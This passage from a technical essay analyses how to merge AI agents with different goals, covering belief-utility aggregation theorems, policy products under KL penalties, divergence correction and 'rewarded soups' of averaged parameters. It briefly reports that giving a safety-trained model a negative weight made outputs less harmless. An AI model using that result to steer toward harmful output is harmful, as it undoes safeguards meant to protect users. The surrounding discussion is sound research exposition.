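Alice and Bob both prefer X to Y. X raises Bob's chance from 50% to 90%, by his estimate, and gives Alice a 1% chance instead of none. But the machine assigns a low probability to a dry day, so it scores X at about 0.05 and Y at 0.25, and chooses Y. Giving Alice more weight doesn't solve this, since we can make her 1% as small as we like. If the machine adopts Bob's beliefs, the same thing happens with the names swapped. A probability in between has both problems at suitable odds. Only a machine that ignores one of the two utilities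 avoids them.

Critch's machine avoids the impossibility result because it doesn't keep beliefs and values separate. The weight it gives Alice's utility depends on how well she predicted the weather. It is still formally an expected-utility maximiser because of the imaginary coin, but the coin makes what is worth wanting depend on what is true. Savage's theory doesn't allow this, because it requires an outcome to have the same value whatever the facts are.

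### Agreeing for opposite reasons

Perhaps the machine was right to be indifferent to the bet. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) argues that a shared preference carries no weight when it rests on conflicting reasons. Suppose everyone in a poor country wants a bridge to its fast-modernising neighbour. Some want it because they expect it to end the old way of life, which they dislike. Others love the old way of life and expect the bridge to make things a little more convenient without changing it. An observer deciding whether to build the bridge can't accept both sets of reasons, and the fact that everyone wants it is not a further reason. Alice and Bob's bet has the same structure, since she likes it because she thinks rain is likely and he likes it because he thinks rain is unlikely.

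*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes a more alarming case, in which two gentlemen are considering a duel. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to calling it off and −5 to dying, and each is at least 85% sure of winning. At 85% the duel is worth 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1 to each, so both want to fight, and a machine following Critch's rule on their behalf would arrange the duel. At even odds it would be worth −2 to each.

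Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler propose that the group defer to its members only on options where they all agree about the probabilities. They prove that the group's utility function is then a weighted sum of its members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted sum of theirs. With equal weights, the merged machine puts the chance of rain at 50% and is indifferent between the bet and the coin toss.

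This may throw out too much, because people who disagree about the odds can still have good reasons to trade. *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2014) gives the example of a computer scientist who is 90% sure that her start-up will succeed but can't face risking $1 million of her own. An investor who puts the chance at 30% supplies the money in return for half of the $10 million profit. Both would still accept the deal if they shared her estimate. The paper therefore proposes testing whether there is any single belief at which everyone would prefer the deal. The start-up deal passes this test, but the bet on the cake fails because Alice prefers it to a coin toss only if the chance of rain is above 50%, and Bob only if it is below.

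Gayer, Gilboa and colleagues (2014), in *Pareto Efficiency with Different Beliefs*, suggest a stricter test, which requires everyone to prefer the deal under *each* party's beliefs. If the founder secretly believed her chance of success was 10%, the deal would still pass the looser test because both would accept it at 30%, but it would fail the stricter one because at 10% the investor should expect to lose $400,000.

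One reply denies that there are two kinds of disagreement. *Fully Bayesian Aggregation* (Dietrich, 2021), in a review of the debate, describes a strongly behaviourist view on which probabilities are only a device for representing preferences. Alice and Bob then share a preference for the bet and have no conflicting reasons for it. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler accept that this view is coherent, but point out that we criticise people's probabilities in a way we don't criticise their taste in fruit.

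A better reply, for a merger, is that Mongin's argument is about what an outside observer should endorse, whereas Alice and Bob are deciding for themselves. Each thinks 50% is badly wrong, and both expect to do better from a machine that doesn't use it, so neither has a reason to accept one that does. This seems right about what they would agree to. Whether they should agree to it depends on what is at stake, since the bet only decides who gets the cake, while the duel kills someone.

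Alice and Bob should also ask why they still disagree. Robert Aumann proved that two people who start with the same probabilities, and whose current probabilities are common knowledge, can't disagree. So Critch's assumptions fit only parties that started with different probabilities. In practice, Bob may disagree with Alice only because he has seen a forecast that she hasn't. Critch suggests that she might then give up some of her weight in exchange for his information, but the recursion doesn't cover that trade.

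### Could an averaged network keep score?

The optimal merged agent has to keep two sets of beliefs and a running weight. It can't work out the weight from what the parties believe now. Once it has rained, Alice and Bob are both certain that it rained, and their present beliefs don't show which of them expected it. The agent must therefore store either the weight or both parties' original beliefs and the full record of observations.

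An agent can be rational without any of this. Dietrich proves that a group can maximise expected utility and update by Bayes' rule if it adds its members' utilities and takes a geometric average of their probabilities, which means raising each probability to a fixed power, multiplying the results and rescaling. Ordinary averaging fails because the answer depends on whether the group averages before or after learning a new fact. In Dietrich's version of the duel, the probability that one gentleman is the stronger is 83% if the group averages first, but 72% if its members learn the fact first. The weights in Dietrich's rule don't depend on anyone's beliefs, so the group gives up the deals that come from disagreement, such as the bet on the cake.

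None of these results is about neural networks, so we can only infer what they imply for parameter averaging. The mixing weight λ can't be the running weight, because developers choose it once and the parameters stay fixed while the network runs. Averaging probably doesn't preserve the two separate sets of beliefs either. If one parent gives rain a 90% chance and the other gives it 10%, the merged network gives it 50%, even in the ideal case where averaging the parameters averages the outputs.

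A running weight could in principle exist outside the parameters. For example, a language model's prompt can contain a record of the weather. But to use that record, the merged network would have to work out what each parent would have predicted, compare both predictions with the record, and move toward the better forecaster's goal. Neither parent needed that calculation in training, and averaging seems unlikely to create it. More plausibly, text that resembles one parent's training data might bring out that parent's habits, including its goal, whether or not that parent's predictions were accurate.

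The loss is probably small for many merges. Two summarisers fine-tuned from the same model are likely to share nearly all their beliefs about the world, so Critch's rule stays close to a fixed weighted sum. The loss matters more if the parents learned conflicting beliefs. Developers could then run both parents side by side, with a separate program that records how well each one predicts and adjusts its influence on decisions. This would be much closer to Critch's machine but would require running two networks instead of one.

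## Combining the choices of two agents

Merging would be easier to understand if we could combine the agents' policies instead of their parameters. Suppose we keep both summarisers running and compute a new probability for every possible summary from the probabilities the two give it. If both parents trained with the same KL penalty, multiplying their probabilities, rather than averaging them, gives exactly the weighted-sum compromise of Harsanyi's theorem for a single choice.

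### What a policy reveals about its reward

Fine-tuning with the penalty maximises E[r] − β · D_KL(π ‖ π_ref), and the best policy for this objective has a simple form, which *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) derives in a few lines. For one prompt, the objective is

Σ π(y) · r(y) − β Σ π(y) · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)),

where both sums run over the possible replies y. Adding a little probability to reply y changes the objective at a rate of

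r(y) − β · log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − β.

The probabilities have to sum to 1, so one reply can gain only if another loses. If the rate were higher for one reply than for another, moving probability toward it would improve the policy. At the best policy the rate is therefore the same for every reply, and solving for π(y) gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, read this as Bayes' rule. The reference policy is the prior, and exp(r/β) plays the part of the evidence.

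Suppose there are three options, A, B and C, a reference policy that gives each a probability of one third, and β = 1. The first parent's rewards are 2 for A, 0 for B and 1.5 for C. The exponentials of these rewards are 7.39, 1 and 4.48. Dividing each by their sum shows that the first parent chooses A 57% of the time, B 8% and C 35%. The second parent's rewards for A and B are swapped, so it chooses A 8% of the time, B 57% and C 35%. Option C is like the lively summary, which both summarisers liked fairly well but neither liked best.

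An ordinary expected-utility maximiser would pick A, and we would learn only that it likes A best. From the first parent's policy, we can also learn by how much. The logarithm of 57.4/34.8 is 0.5, which is the difference between its rewards for A and C. In general, we can recover a parent's reward from its policy as β · log(π/π_ref), up to a constant that doesn't affect its choices.

### Multiplying policies adds rewards

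Now raise the first parent's probabilities to the power w and the second's to the power 1 − w, multiply them, and rescale so that they sum to 1. The two powers of π_ref combine into a single π_ref, the two Zs disappear in the rescaling, and what remains is proportional to

π_ref(y) · exp((w · r₁(y) + (1 − w) · r₂(y))/β).

Training on the weighted sum of the rewards, with the same reference policy and the same β, would produce this same policy. Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, use the rule to generate text from several parents without training a new model. Multiplying the probabilities adds the rewards, so the rule is like Harsanyi's sum, not the geometric successor that multiplied utilities.

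With w = ½, the example gives:

| Policy | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| First parent | 57% | 8% | 35% |
| Second parent | 8% | 57% | 35% |
| Average of the two | 33% | 33% | 35% |
| Product of the two, rescaled | 27% | 27% | 45% |

Averaging the probabilities is the same as tossing a coin to decide which parent chooses, so C can't become more likely than it is under the parents. The product favours C because neither parent gives it a very low probability. The difference grows as the penalty weakens. At β = 0.25, each parent picks its own favourite 88% of the time and C 12% of the time. The average gives C a 12% chance, but the product gives it 79%.

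We can also distinguish the product from the average by removing option B and rescaling each parent's probabilities over the remaining options. Under the product, C stays 1.65 times as likely as A, because the ratio depends only on the summed rewards of A and C. Under the average, C goes from 1.07 times as likely as A to about 1.5 times. The averaged policy's preference for C over A therefore depends on whether a third option is available, which can't happen when a fixed reward is put through the exponential formula. In the terms used for merged systems, the product has a compromise goal and the average is an incoherent mixture.

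The scale problem from the bargain between clips and tacks also arises here in a different form. Multiplying a reward by ten changes the policy unless β is also multiplied by ten, so a policy reveals the reward only in units of β. If the second parent had trained with β = 0.5 and the first with β = 1, a product with equal powers would count the second parent's reward twice as heavily. Agreeing on w = ½ therefore doesn't settle how much each reward counts unless the two parties also compare their penalties.

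Real training doesn't reach the exact optimum. Shi and colleagues show that if every log-probability is within L of its ideal value, and the reference policy's KL divergence from each parent is at most K, the product falls short of the best possible policy by at most 2 · exp(K) · L. In the three-option example K is about 0.3, so errors of 0.1 lead to a shortfall of at most about 0.3. The bound grows exponentially with K, so it soon becomes too loose to be useful for parents that have moved far from the reference.

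The product is also guaranteed to be optimal in a sense that doesn't depend on good training. Any policy that gives some probability to everything the reference policy might do is optimal for the reward β · log(π/π_ref), and the product is exactly optimal for the weighted sum of these implicit rewards. *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) accordingly describes its method as combining the rewards that the trained policies actually represent. If a summariser was supposed to learn faithfulness but learned to copy long stretches of the post, the weighted sum will include a reward for copying. But these implicit rewards are calculated from the finished policies, so they are no better evidence of a goal than a utility function fitted after the fact.

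Kurennoy, Yarullin and Reid (2026), in *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition*, give a reason to use the product that doesn't involve rewards. The product is the policy with the smallest weighted sum of KL divergences from itself to the parents. If the divergences are measured from the parents to the combined policy instead, the plain average has the smallest sum. The first sum is large when the combined policy does things a parent would hardly ever do, and the second is large when it leaves out things a parent often does.

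### When parents show only their favourites

Multiplying the parents' probabilities can select C only because each parent sometimes chooses it. Korbak and colleagues note that without the penalty, the best policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring output. The first parent would then always choose A and the second always B, so the product of their probabilities would be zero for every output.

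A cleverer rule wouldn't help, as an example from Shi and colleagues shows. Suppose there are four options, A, B, C and D. The first parent's reward is 1 for A and −1 for B, and the second parent's is the reverse. One of C and D is worth ½ to both parents, and the other is worth 0 to both. Trained without a penalty, the first parent always chooses A and the second always chooses B, whichever of C and D is the good one. A rule that uses only these two policies must therefore give the same result in both cases. It can't give C and D each a probability above ½, so in one of the two cases its average reward is at most ¼, when ½ was possible.

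Their Theorem 3 generalises the example to any penalty whose slope stays finite as an option's probability falls to zero. With at least four options and two objectives, the loss of any rule that works from the policies can be arbitrarily large, depending on the rewards. The theorem doesn't apply to the KL penalty because its slope becomes infinite at zero. Removing the last bit of an option's probability always increases the penalty by more than it increases the expected reward, so every option keeps some probability, which reflects its reward.

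Shi and colleagues also apply the theorem to parameter averaging. But a network's parameters could hold information about C and D that never affects its choices, and a merge might cause that information to affect the merged system's choices. It isn't clear why averaging would do that, though, so it is safer to assume that the merged system also lacks the preferences that training has erased from both policies.

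A weak penalty is almost as bad in practice. In the three-option example with β = 0.1, the first parent should choose C about 0.7% of the time and B about twice in a billion. If both parents have these probabilities exactly right, the product chooses C 99% of the time. Training is unlikely to make them this accurate, because a model that almost never produces B gets almost no chance to learn from B's score. If each parent instead chooses the other's favourite once in ten thousand times, which most tests would miss, the product chooses C only 25% of the time and A or B the other 75%.

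### From one choice to many

So far we have considered agents that make a single choice. But a language model writes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and a robot moves step by step, so the natural way to apply the product rule is to multiply the parents' probabilities at every step. This generally gives a different result from applying the rule to whole sequences of actions.

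For example, suppose an agent starts in the middle of a corridor, with one goal two steps to the left and another two steps to the right, and stops when it reaches either. One parent steps left 90% of the time at every position, and the other steps right 90% of the time. With equal weights, the stepwise product gives both directions the same value, √(0.9 × 0.1) = 0.3, which rescales to a probability of 0.5. After two steps, the combined agent is equally likely to have reached a goal or returned to the middle, so it needs 4 steps on average. An agent that picked a direction at random at the start and kept to it would need 2 steps.

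Multiplying the two parents' probabilities for each whole trip, taking the square root and rescaling gives nearly the same result as tossing a coin once to choose which parent makes the trip. One parent walks straight to the left goal with probability 0.81 and the other with probability 0.01, so the square root of the product is 0.09. For a trip that doubles back once before reaching that goal, it is only 0.0081. After rescaling, 82% of trips take two steps, and the average is 2.44 steps.

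Hunt, Barreto and colleagues (2019), in *Composing Entropic Policies using Divergence Correction*, explain the error in the stepwise product. Each parent's policy reflects a forecast of how much reward it will collect after each action if it also chooses every later action. The stepwise product adds the two forecasts, as if both parents could choose every later action. Hunt and colleagues prove that the sum is never too low and that the excess depends on how much the parents will disagree later.

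Their divergence correction subtracts this amount. Write Q₁(s, a) and Q₂(s, a) for the parents' forecasts after action a in state s. The correct forecast for the weighted sum of rewards is

w · Q₁(s, a) + (1 − w) · Q₂(s, a) − C(s, a),

and the correction C satisfies

C(s, a) = −βγ · E[log Σ π₁(a′)^w · π₂(a′)^(1−w) · exp(−C(s′, a′)/β)].

Here s′ is the next state, the sum runs over the actions a′ available there, and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. β is the strength of the reward for randomness, which Hunt and colleagues use instead of a penalty for distance from a reference policy. If the parents agree at the next state and at all later ones, the sum is 1, so its logarithm is 0 and C is 0. If they disagree, the sum is below 1 and C is positive. Because C appears on both sides, disagreement several steps away also counts against the action that leads to it.

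In the corridor with β and γ equal to 1, the corrected agent still chooses at random in the middle, but one step to the right of the middle it continues right 82% of the time rather than 50%. Its trips take 2.44 steps on average, the same as under the product over whole trips.

The stepwise product can also fail when both parents head the same way. Hunt and colleagues built tasks they call "tricky", in which each parent can earn 1 at a place of its own or 0.75 at a place that rewards both. With equal weights, the shared place is best, since its average reward is 0.75, against 0.5 at either private place. But the private places lie close together, so both parents head towards them, and the stepwise product follows to a spot where it can satisfy only one. In a small grid world, the corrected agent went to the shared place. It also behaved much better than the uncorrected product in simulations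 of a moving point, a jointed arm, a jumping ball and a four-legged "ant".

The correction requires training a third function for every pair of parents, with the state, the action and the weight as inputs. This function is much harder to estimate for more than two parents, and the agents need experience of the environment to learn it. A simpler version that learns C only for equal weights and scales it for the others did almost as well on most of the tasks. Hunt and colleagues also tested a cautious alternative, which estimates how well each parent would do on the combined reward and favours the actions that score best on the higher of the two estimates. It is guaranteed to do at least as well as either parent, but like the plain product, it missed the shared place in the grid world.

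The same problem arises in text on a smaller scale. In an example from Kurennoy and colleagues, two language models both choose one opening token with probability 3/8 and another with probability 5/8. After the first opening, they assign identical probabilities to the continuations. After the second, each gives 90% probability to a different continuation. The stepwise product chooses the second opening 5/8 of the time, because the models' probabilities for the openings are the same. The product over complete replies chooses it only half the time, because it also accounts for the disagreement over the continuation.

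Kurennoy and colleagues study a correction that needs no extra training. The combined model writes several complete replies by the stepwise rule and records how much the parents disagreed during each one. It starts with the first reply and considers the others in turn, always switching to one with less disagreement than its current reply and sometimes to one with more. On problems small enough to calculate exactly, a single comparison removed roughly 70–95% of the average error. However, the number of replies needed can grow exponentially with their length.

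Whether language models need the repair is less clear. Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the gap for replies of 96 tokens and three combinations of rewards. Replacing the stepwise product with the product over whole replies barely changed the combined reward and moved the policy further from one trained directly on that reward. The stepwise rule seems good enough for short replies. An agent that takes hundreds of actions, some irreversible, is more like the walker in the corridor, so it may need the repair.

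### Tests on language models

Shi and colleagues tested the stepwise product on almost exactly the case of the two summarisers. They trained one copy of a language model on a reward model for summary quality and another on a reward model for faithfulness, then combined them at eleven weightings. The combined model generally achieved better trade-offs than both parameter averaging and models trained directly on the weighted sum of the rewards. Its advantage over direct training is odd, since in theory the product can at best equal it. Direct training may have fallen short of its optimum, or the product may have scored higher by drifting further from the reference policy, which Shi and colleagues couldn't measure in their set-up. On a different task, balancing harmlessness against humour, direct training did better than the product.

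The rule also allows negative weights. Shi and colleagues gave a weight of 5 to a model trained to be more helpful and −4 to one trained to be safer, which lowered the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. A policy trained to avoid something evidently contains enough information to steer toward it.

*Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (Liang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) uses the product during training. Its method, PRISM, gives each reward its own policy. It also adds a negative policy for replies that fail on any of the rewards, and the combined policy subtracts this negative policy's influence. All the policies share one network, differ mainly in a short learned prefix, and learn from replies that the combined policy writes. Because the policies are trained together, PRISM is a test of the product as an alternative to adding up rewards before training, and only indirectly a test of merging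 separate agents.

The largest gain came with a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. The share of replies that were both correct and properly formatted rose to 28%, compared with 10% for the best method that combines rewards first. Most of this gain came from formatting, which improved from 28% to 81%, while accuracy rose from 31% to 33%. With a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, PRISM led by only 0.6 points overall. Liang and colleagues report a lead of 8 points for a smaller Qwen model, but one of the averages behind that figure doesn't match its components, and recalculating it reduces the lead to about 2.6 points. The weights did work as controls, since giving correctness, format or length of reasoning the largest weight produced the best result on that measure. But those aims seldom conflict outright, so the results are better evidence about combining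 skills than about combining goals.

PoEM is the more direct test because it compares the product with the policy that the product is supposed to equal. Hamidieh and colleagues trained copies of a small Qwen model separately, each on one reward, and trained another copy on a weighted sum of those rewards. They then checked whether the product of the separate copies matched that copy in both the reward it earned and its probabilities. The rewards included 20 simple measures of text, such as formality and readability, in combinations of 2 to 16, as well as learned reward models for qualities such as helpfulness and harmlessness.

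Two parents were trained on mathematics problems, one for correct answers and the other for answers of limited length. At all three weightings, the product came within 1.3 percentage points of the directly trained model's accuracy and within 15 tokens of its average answer length, while the better single parent was off by up to 10 points or 88 tokens. Across the 11 combinations of reward models, the product recovered a median of 78% to 108% of the reward gained by direct training, depending on the set of parents. In every case, its probabilities were closer to the directly trained model's than the reference policy's were.

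The simple text measures needed an adjustment. The training methods were GRPO, which divides each reward by its spread across replies to the same prompt, and DPO, which learns only which of two replies was better. Both discard the scale of the reward, so reward can no longer be recovered from the parents' policies in units of a common β. The weighted changes partly cancel, and the product's combined change is too small. Hamidieh and colleagues therefore multiplied it by a factor calculated from the parents, which is about 1.4 for two unrelated parents with equal weights. With this adjustment, the product's median recovery was at least 83% of the reward gain.

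But policies that earned the same reward didn't always behave the same way. When the parents were trained with GRPO, learning from replies they wrote themselves, the product was closer to the directly trained policy than the reference was for all 32 combinations. When the parents were trained with DPO on a fixed set of replies, this was true for only 13 of 32, even though the rewards matched about as well as they did with GRPO.

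Hamidieh and colleagues also tried to predict the result of training on a reward that none of the parents had seen. They sampled several replies to each of a few hundred prompts and scored them with the new reward. They then found the weights on the parents' implicit rewards that best fit those scores, and used the quality of the fit to decide whether to trust the prediction. Of the 23 predictions that passed this check, 3 failed badly, meaning they recovered less than half of the reward gain and ended up no closer to the trained policy than the reference was. Of the 27 that didn't pass, 15 failed badly. The check can miss rare behaviour that doesn't appear in the sample, such as an exploit of the reward. The models had at most 1.7 billion parameters.

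They found that the weight updates of the 20 copies trained on simple text measures were nearly orthogonal, so the copies had changed their parameters in almost unrelated directions. But the changes in the copies' policies overlapped heavily, and varied along only about half as many directions as the rewards. Two agents can therefore learn to behave in similar ways even when their parameters look unrelated.

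## When averaging parameters approximates a compromise between goals

Multiplying two parents' probabilities gives a weighted-sum compromise between their goals, but requires running both networks for every token. Averaging the parents' parameters gives a single network that takes no more compute to run than either parent. If both parents started from the same network and fine-tuning changed their parameters only slightly, the averaged network behaves much like the product of their probabilities.

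### Why small updates average well

A language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, then exponentiates the logits and rescales the results into probabilities. Adding logits therefore multiplies probabilities. If the averaged network's logits are the averages of its parents' logits, it follows the stepwise product rule exactly and has the same trouble with long sequences of actions.

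For small updates, averaging the parameters nearly averages the logits. Write f(θ) for one logit on one prompt. From the averaged parameters θ_λ, we reach the first parent by moving λ(θ₁ − θ₂) and the second by moving (1 − λ)(θ₂ − θ₁). Over a short distance, f changes by a fixed slope times the move. If we now average f(θ₁) and f(θ₂) with weights 1 − λ and λ, the two changes cancel, which leaves

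f(θ_λ) ≈ (1 − λ)f(θ₁) + λf(θ₂).

*Rewarded soups* (Rame, Couairon and colleagues, 2023) gives this argument and shows that the error grows with the square of the distance between the parents.

The toy network with output dhz shows how quickly that happens. Set z to 1 and start from d = h = 1. One parent raises d to 1.1 and the other raises h to 1.1, so both output 1.1. Their average has d = h = 1.05 and outputs 1.1025. The error of 0.0025 is 2.5% of the change from training. If the updates are ten times larger, both parents output 2 and their average outputs 2.25. The error is then a hundred times larger and equals 25% of the change.

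### How small is small enough?

The error in the toy network arises because d and h multiply each other. If the parents differ in only one of them, there is no error, however far apart they are. So "small" means that the interactions between changes are small compared with the changes themselves, and the distance between the parents is only a rough guide to this.

Shi and colleagues point out that if the parents differ only in a final layer that is a linear projection, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their logits, however far apart the parameters are. They also made parameter averaging work worse without changing either parent's behaviour. Transformers, the usual architecture for language models, work out how strongly each token influences the others by multiplying two sets of parameters, so flipping the sign of both sets leaves the network's behaviour unchanged. They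 did this in the last two layers of one parent. The parameter average performed about as well as the product before the flip, but noticeably worse afterwards.

The remaining error must also be small compared with the logit differences that determine the agent's choices. An error of 0.1 in a logit difference changes the odds between two tokens by only about 10%, but errors in the same direction add up over a long reply.

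Updates can also be too small for us to tell a compromise goal from an incoherent mixture. The linear approximation applies to probabilities as well as logits, so if the parents' policies hardly differ, the product and the plain average of the probabilities are almost the same. If β is 10 instead of 1 in the earlier example with options A, B and C, the product chooses C 34.5% of the time and the average 34.3%. The interesting merges are those where a small change in the parameters has changed behaviour a lot. Such merges seem plausible for large networks, since many tiny parameter changes can add up to a large change in a logit, but the argument doesn't guarantee them.

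Song and Zheng attribute the success of averaging to linear mode connectivity, meaning that performance doesn't drop along the straight line between two networks' parameters. Networks fine-tuned from the same starting parameters tend to have this property. Researchers have observed it in trained networks, but nobody has a full theory of when it holds.

### Rewarded soups

Rame and colleagues ran the founding experiment on goals. They averaged networks trained on different rewards and called the result a "rewarded soup", after "model soup", the existing name for an average of networks trained on the same objective. They started with LLaMA-7b, a 7-billion-parameter language model, already trained to follow instructions. They trained two adapters for it by reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, each using a different reward model. One reward model scored one-sentence summaries for completeness,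 and the other scored them for factual accuracy. The researchers moved λ from 0 to 1 and scored each averaged network with both reward models.

They state two working hypotheses. One is a version of linear mode connectivity for rewards: for every λ, and for both rewards,

R(θ_λ) ≥ (1 − λ)R(θ₁) + λR(θ₂).

The right-hand side is what we would get by choosing a parent at random for each post, with probability λ of choosing the second. An averaged network that satisfies the inequality is therefore at least as good as this random choice.

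The other hypothesis is that the averages are Pareto-optimal and cover every possible trade-off. If so, for any weighting of the two rewards, some value of λ gives the best network that the same kind of fine-tuning can reach. Nobody knows the true limits, so Rame and colleagues compared the averages with networks trained directly on weighted sums of the two rewards.

On both news articles and Reddit posts, the averaged networks scored above the coin-toss line and close to the directly trained networks. Rame and colleagues compared the whole range of trade-offs by measuring the area between each set of results and an ideal point, so a smaller area is better. For news, the area was 0.367 for the averages and 0.340 for direct training. For Reddit posts, the averages did slightly better, at 1.176 against 1.186. Averaging the networks from two training runs therefore roughly matched a series of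 runs at different weightings. The averaged networks' summaries also stayed grammatical, and Rame and colleagues found no drop in general measures of text quality.

The pattern held in other settings. They averaged image-captioning networks trained on two different measures of caption quality, and the averages and direct training both had an area of 0.140. Averaging the networks' predictions worked better than averaging their parameters but took twice as much computation to run. They also trained two simulated humanoids to move, one for speed alone and the other for speed minus a penalty on effort. Averaging these policies gave a good balance of risk and caution, though training directly on an equal mixture of the two goals did slightly better.

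Some of these successes may have little to do with compromise. In an experiment on image generation, giving the second parent a share of 10% or 20% improved the score even on the first parent's reward. Rame and colleagues suggest that averaging also smooths out noise from training, as it does for networks with the same objective, which could help a soup beat direct training.

The results also depended on how well the rewards agreed. In captioning, the soup had its largest advantage when the measures were similar, and direct training did better when one measure was an outlier. In image generation, results got worse when the researchers added a reward that conflicted with image quality. They acknowledge that soups are likely to do less well when the rewards are fully opposed. The summarisers are a fairly easy test because completeness and accuracy conflict only some of the time.

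### Why λ is not a bargaining weight

Rame and colleagues also analyse a simple case in which we can calculate the best λ. Suppose each parent sits at the peak of its own reward, and the reward falls off with the square of the distance from that peak:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖².

A large ηᵢ means a steep peak. This is a reasonable approximation near a peak, where the slope is zero and the curvature dominates.

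The parties want to maximise w₁R₁ + w₂R₂, where w₁ and w₂ are their bargaining weights. At the maximum the slope is zero, so

w₁η₁(θ − θ₁) + w₂η₂(θ − θ₂) = 0,

and solving for θ gives

θ = (w₁η₁θ₁ + w₂η₂θ₂) / (w₁η₁ + w₂η₂).

The best network is a weighted average of the parents, with each parent's share proportional to wᵢηᵢ instead of its bargaining weight wᵢ. Suppose η₁ = 4 and η₂ = 1. An equal average is then optimal when 4w₁ = w₂, so the bargaining weights must be 20% and 80%. If the parties agreed on equal weights, the first parent's share should be 80%.

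If the parents are one unit apart, then halfway between them the first reward has lost 4 × ¼ = 1 and the second has lost ¼, for a total of 1.25. If the first parent's share of the average is 80%, the losses are 0.16 and 0.64, and the total falls to 0.8. The total is lower closer to the first parent because the first reward drops more steeply away from its peak.

The same calculation explains why a soup does better than choosing one of the two parents by a fair coin toss. At the midpoint between the parents, each reward falls by only a quarter of the amount it would fall at the other parent, compared with half on average for the coin toss.

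Steepness may differ simply because the rewards use different units. Multiplying a reward by four also multiplies its η by four, as when the clip-maximiser changed how it counted clips. The KL penalty can also make steepness differ. Each parent's full objective is its reward minus the penalty, and Shi and colleagues note that this objective equals a constant minus β times the KL divergence from that parent's ideal policy. If the parents used the same β and their policies are still similar, both objectives therefore fall off at the same rate in any given direction, and λ = w₂ is the right choice. If the first parent's β was four times as large, its peak is four times as steep, and a half-half average gives the 20-80 compromise. The product rule gives the same result in both cases.

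Developers wouldn't have to measure any curvature to correct for this. From Rame and colleagues' proof, the best λ in this setting is

λ = w₂L₂ / (w₁L₁ + w₂L₂),

where L₁ is how much the first reward drops when we replace the first parent with the second, and L₂ is the drop in the second reward when we do the reverse. Both can be found by running the parents and scoring them. If we rescale each reward to be 1 for its own parent and 0 for the other, L₁ and L₂ are equal, so λ equals the bargaining weight. This is the range normalisation from the bargain over clips and tacks, except that the other parent takes the place of the worst available outcome. Choosing λ = ½ without checking therefore amounts to accepting that normalisation, which the parties may never have discussed.

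### When the best compromise isn't an average

So far we have assumed that each reward falls off equally fast in every direction. If one reward is steeper in some directions and the other is steeper in others, the best λ depends on the direction. An average uses a single λ for every direction, so the best network generally lies off the line between the parents.

*Bone Soups* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two parameters, x and y. The first reward is −(x − 1)² − (y − 1)², which peaks at (1, 1). The second is −(x − 3)² − 4(y + 1)², which peaks at (3, −1). With equal bargaining weights, the best point is (2, −0.6), where the rewards average −2.6. Averaging the parents equally gives (2, 0), where the rewards average −3.5. Most of this loss comes from the choice of λ. With λ = 5/7, the value given by the formula above, the average reward rises to about −2.86. The remaining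 loss of 0.26 arises because the best point is not on the line between the parents.

Rame and colleagues put a limit on how far a soup can score below the best possible network when the two rewards curve along the same set of directions. The limit depends on M, the largest ratio between the two rewards' steepness in any direction. Suppose we scale each reward to be 1 for the parent trained on it and 0 for the other parent, and weight the two rewards equally. An equal average of the parents' parameters then scores 0.75. If M is 2, no network can score more than about 0.78, so the soup is nearly optimal, but if M is 10, the maximum is about 0.92. M is probably larger for rewards that conflict more, which may partly explain why soups do worse with them.

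One remedy is to give each parameter its own mixing weight, but that requires estimating how sensitive the network is to each one. Xie and colleagues instead train each parent on a mixture of the rewards, with 60% to 80% of the weight on its own reward. In the two-parameter example, parents trained on 60-40 and 40-60 mixtures average to about (2, −0.58), which is very close to the best point. On LLaMA-2 7B, this method beat an ordinary soup at trading off helpfulness against harmlessness, scoring 1.24 to 1.06 on an area measure where higher is better. The method works well for making one adjustable model, but it doesn't help two agents that have already trained on separate goals, because both parents must be trained on mixed rewards before the merge.

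### A counterexample

These calculations assume the rewards are smooth hills in parameter space. Shi and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that without such an assumption, the best compromise may not be any average of the parents, even if every parent is perfectly trained.

The proof for the KL penalty uses three possible replies and three parents. Each parent gets a reward of 1 for its own reply and 0 for the other two. The reference policy gives the replies equal probability, and β is 1, so a perfectly trained parent gives its own reply a logit of 1 and the other two a logit of 0.

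The network has three hidden units, and each parent uses a different one. In each parent, an incoming parameter of 1 switches the unit on, and an outgoing parameter of 1 passes the unit's value to the logit of that parent's reply. The parent's other parameters are 0. If a parent's share of the average is λᵢ, both parameters shrink to λᵢ. The network multiplies them, so the reply's logit becomes λᵢ². Under the product rule, it would have been λᵢ.

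Now suppose the bargaining weights are 0, ⅓ and ⅔. The best policy's logits rise in steps of ⅓, so the merged network needs

λ₁² = t, λ₂² = t + ⅓, λ₃² = t + ⅔

for some t that isn't negative. But then the three shares add up to at least √⅓ + √⅔, or about 1.39, and shares have to add up to 1. No average of the parents gives the best policy.

The error is fairly mild. Merging only the first two parents in equal shares gives logits of ¼, ¼ and 0 instead of ½, ½ and 0. The merged network still gives the two goals equal weight, but it stays closer to the reference policy, as if β had been twice as large. Unequal shares also shift the balance between the goals. Shares of ⅓ and ⅔ give logits of 1/9 and 4/9, so the second goal counts four times as much as the first instead of twice as much.

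The proof also depends on choosing the parents' parameters by hand. If all three parents had used the *same* hidden unit and differed only in their outgoing parameters, their policies would have been the same, but every average would have matched the product rule. So we can't tell from the parents' behaviour alone whether their average will be a compromise.

### Averages against products

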